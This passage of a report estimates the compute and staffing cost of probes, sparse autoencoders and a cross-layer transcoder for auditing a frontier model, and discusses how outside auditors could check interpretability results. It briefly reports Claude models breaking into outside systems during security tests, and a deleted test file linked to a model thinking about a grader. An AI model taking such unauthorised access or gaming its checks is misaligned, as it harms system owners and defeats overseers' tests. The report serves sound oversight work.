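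The smallest programme trains 1,000 probes, each on 4,000 labelled examples of 200 tokens, and retrains them for 20 versions of the model. The middle one trains one SAE at each of six layers, with the same width and token budget as OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4. The largest trains a CLT and an SAE at every site. All training is dense, and an open language model labels and tests the latents.

| | Probes only | SAEs at six layers | Full suite with a CLT |
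|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Latents | None | 16.8 million per SAE | 524,288 per layer in the CLT, 1 million in each of 372 SAEs |
| Tokens | 0.8 billion per version | 40 billion | 16 billion |
| Share of training compute used | 0.013% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Compute cost | $27,000 | $1.7 million | $16 million |
| Labels | $4,000 | $580,000 | $2.6 million |
| Storing activations, per month | $520 for one layer | $160,000 | $5.2 million |
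| H100s needed to hold the tool in training | None extra | 110 per SAE | 13,500 for the CLT |

A thousand probes use about an eighth of the smallest budget. The rest would pay for six SAEs with a million latents each, trained on 16 billion tokens, which take 0.03 percent of the model's training compute and cost about $69,000. A developer of this size can therefore easily afford a single SAE on one layer, like the one Anthropic describes for Mythos Preview.

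These percentages would be higher for a smaller model. The middle programme would take about 11 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, because the compute needed for the SAEs would fall much less than the compute needed to train the model.

The same percentages also give rough running times. If the developer trained the model in 60 days and could use the whole cluster again at the same efficiency, the middle programme would take 12 hours and the full suite four and a half days. The estimate for the full suite is optimistic, because the CLT that Draye and colleagues trained took about five times as many GPU-hours as its arithmetic alone would need. At that rate, the CLT here would take the whole cluster about 20 days, although sparse kernels could shorten this.

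The full suite would therefore take about half of the six weeks Anthropic had between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its system card. Researchers would still have to read the graphs, and at four hours each, one person working full time would get through 60 in six weeks. A CLT makes more sense for studying a base model over several months. The results could then guide simpler checks on the final version.

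The middle programme fits the schedule better. Its SAEs could be ready within days on part of a large cluster, and an automated system like Anthropic's could use them to select transcripts for people to read. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, the SAEs would have latents for concepts that occur as rarely as about once in 16 million tokens, if few latents were dead.

Probes are the only one of the three that a developer could retrain and run within a 24-hour review. One version takes about 450 GPU-hours, or four and a half hours on 100 H100s.

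Ten researchers at $500,000 each per year cost about $1 million over a ten-week release cycle. That is 35 times the compute cost of the probes and more than half that of the SAEs, but only a sixteenth of that of the full suite. A developer with few interpretability researchers would gain little from a larger compute budget unless it also automated the analysis.

The full suite's 7.7 percent is a share of the compute for the final training run, while the 1 to 2 percent reported for Superalignment was a share of all OpenAI's compute. A developer also uses compute for experiments and for serving customers. If the final training run made up a tenth of the developer's total, the full suite would take about 0.8 percent of that total and the six SAEs 0.08 percent. A team with Superalignment's reported share could then run the full suite for one model, but would have little compute left for other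 work. Running it for five models a year at this scale would take about 4 percent of the total, which is more than that share.

### What outside auditors would need

Anyone can train interpretability tools on a model with public weights. For a closed model, outsiders normally see only the text it produces and have to rely on the developer's account of what happens inside.

Some auditors receive material that developers don't publish. For its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other material from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, METR's *Frontier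 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Documents and answers like these let an auditor check a developer's reasoning, but checking an interpretability result would also require activations or a way to run the tools.

Preparing evidence for an auditor can be useful in itself. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Later, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

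An auditor of a model's internals would first need to know which version the developer had examined. If the developer built its tools on an early snapshot, the auditor should be able to run them on the released model and measure how well they fit it. The auditor would also need to choose some of the text used to test the tools, because the developer could otherwise present only cases where they worked.

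The amount of data from 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each is manageable. Their 16-bit activations from six layers of the invented model take up about 20 terabytes. If the developer supplied only active latents, at 300 per token in each layer and six bytes each, the total would be about 1 terabyte. Training a new SAE requires much more storage, since activations for 40 billion tokens take up 1.3 petabytes for a single layer. An auditor would have to do that training on the developer's own machines.

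Developers have reason to keep raw activations private, because a competitor could train a model to imitate them and even their length reveals something about the model's design. Sharing only the latents reduces this risk, but then the auditor misses whatever the developer's SAE fails to capture. In the case of the deleted test file, an auditor with only the latents from Mythos Preview would have found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader.

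A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to work on a secure system inside the company. The auditor would bring labelled examples, train probes on the released model and take away only the scores. This would require little compute, keep the activations private and avoid depending on the developer's SAEs. The auditor could also keep the test questions secret until the model was final.

The auditor could test the developer's more elaborate tools by having a separate team train a hidden flaw into a copy of the model. Only that team and the auditor would know what the flaw was, and the developer's interpretability staff would try to find it. Repeated failure would be a good reason to give less weight to the tools' results when they show no flaws, though success would not prove that the tools can find every flaw.

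METR published its review of the sabotage report a month after the date of the version it examined. An audit of activations that took as long would take almost half of the ten weeks between Anthropic's two latest Fable releases.
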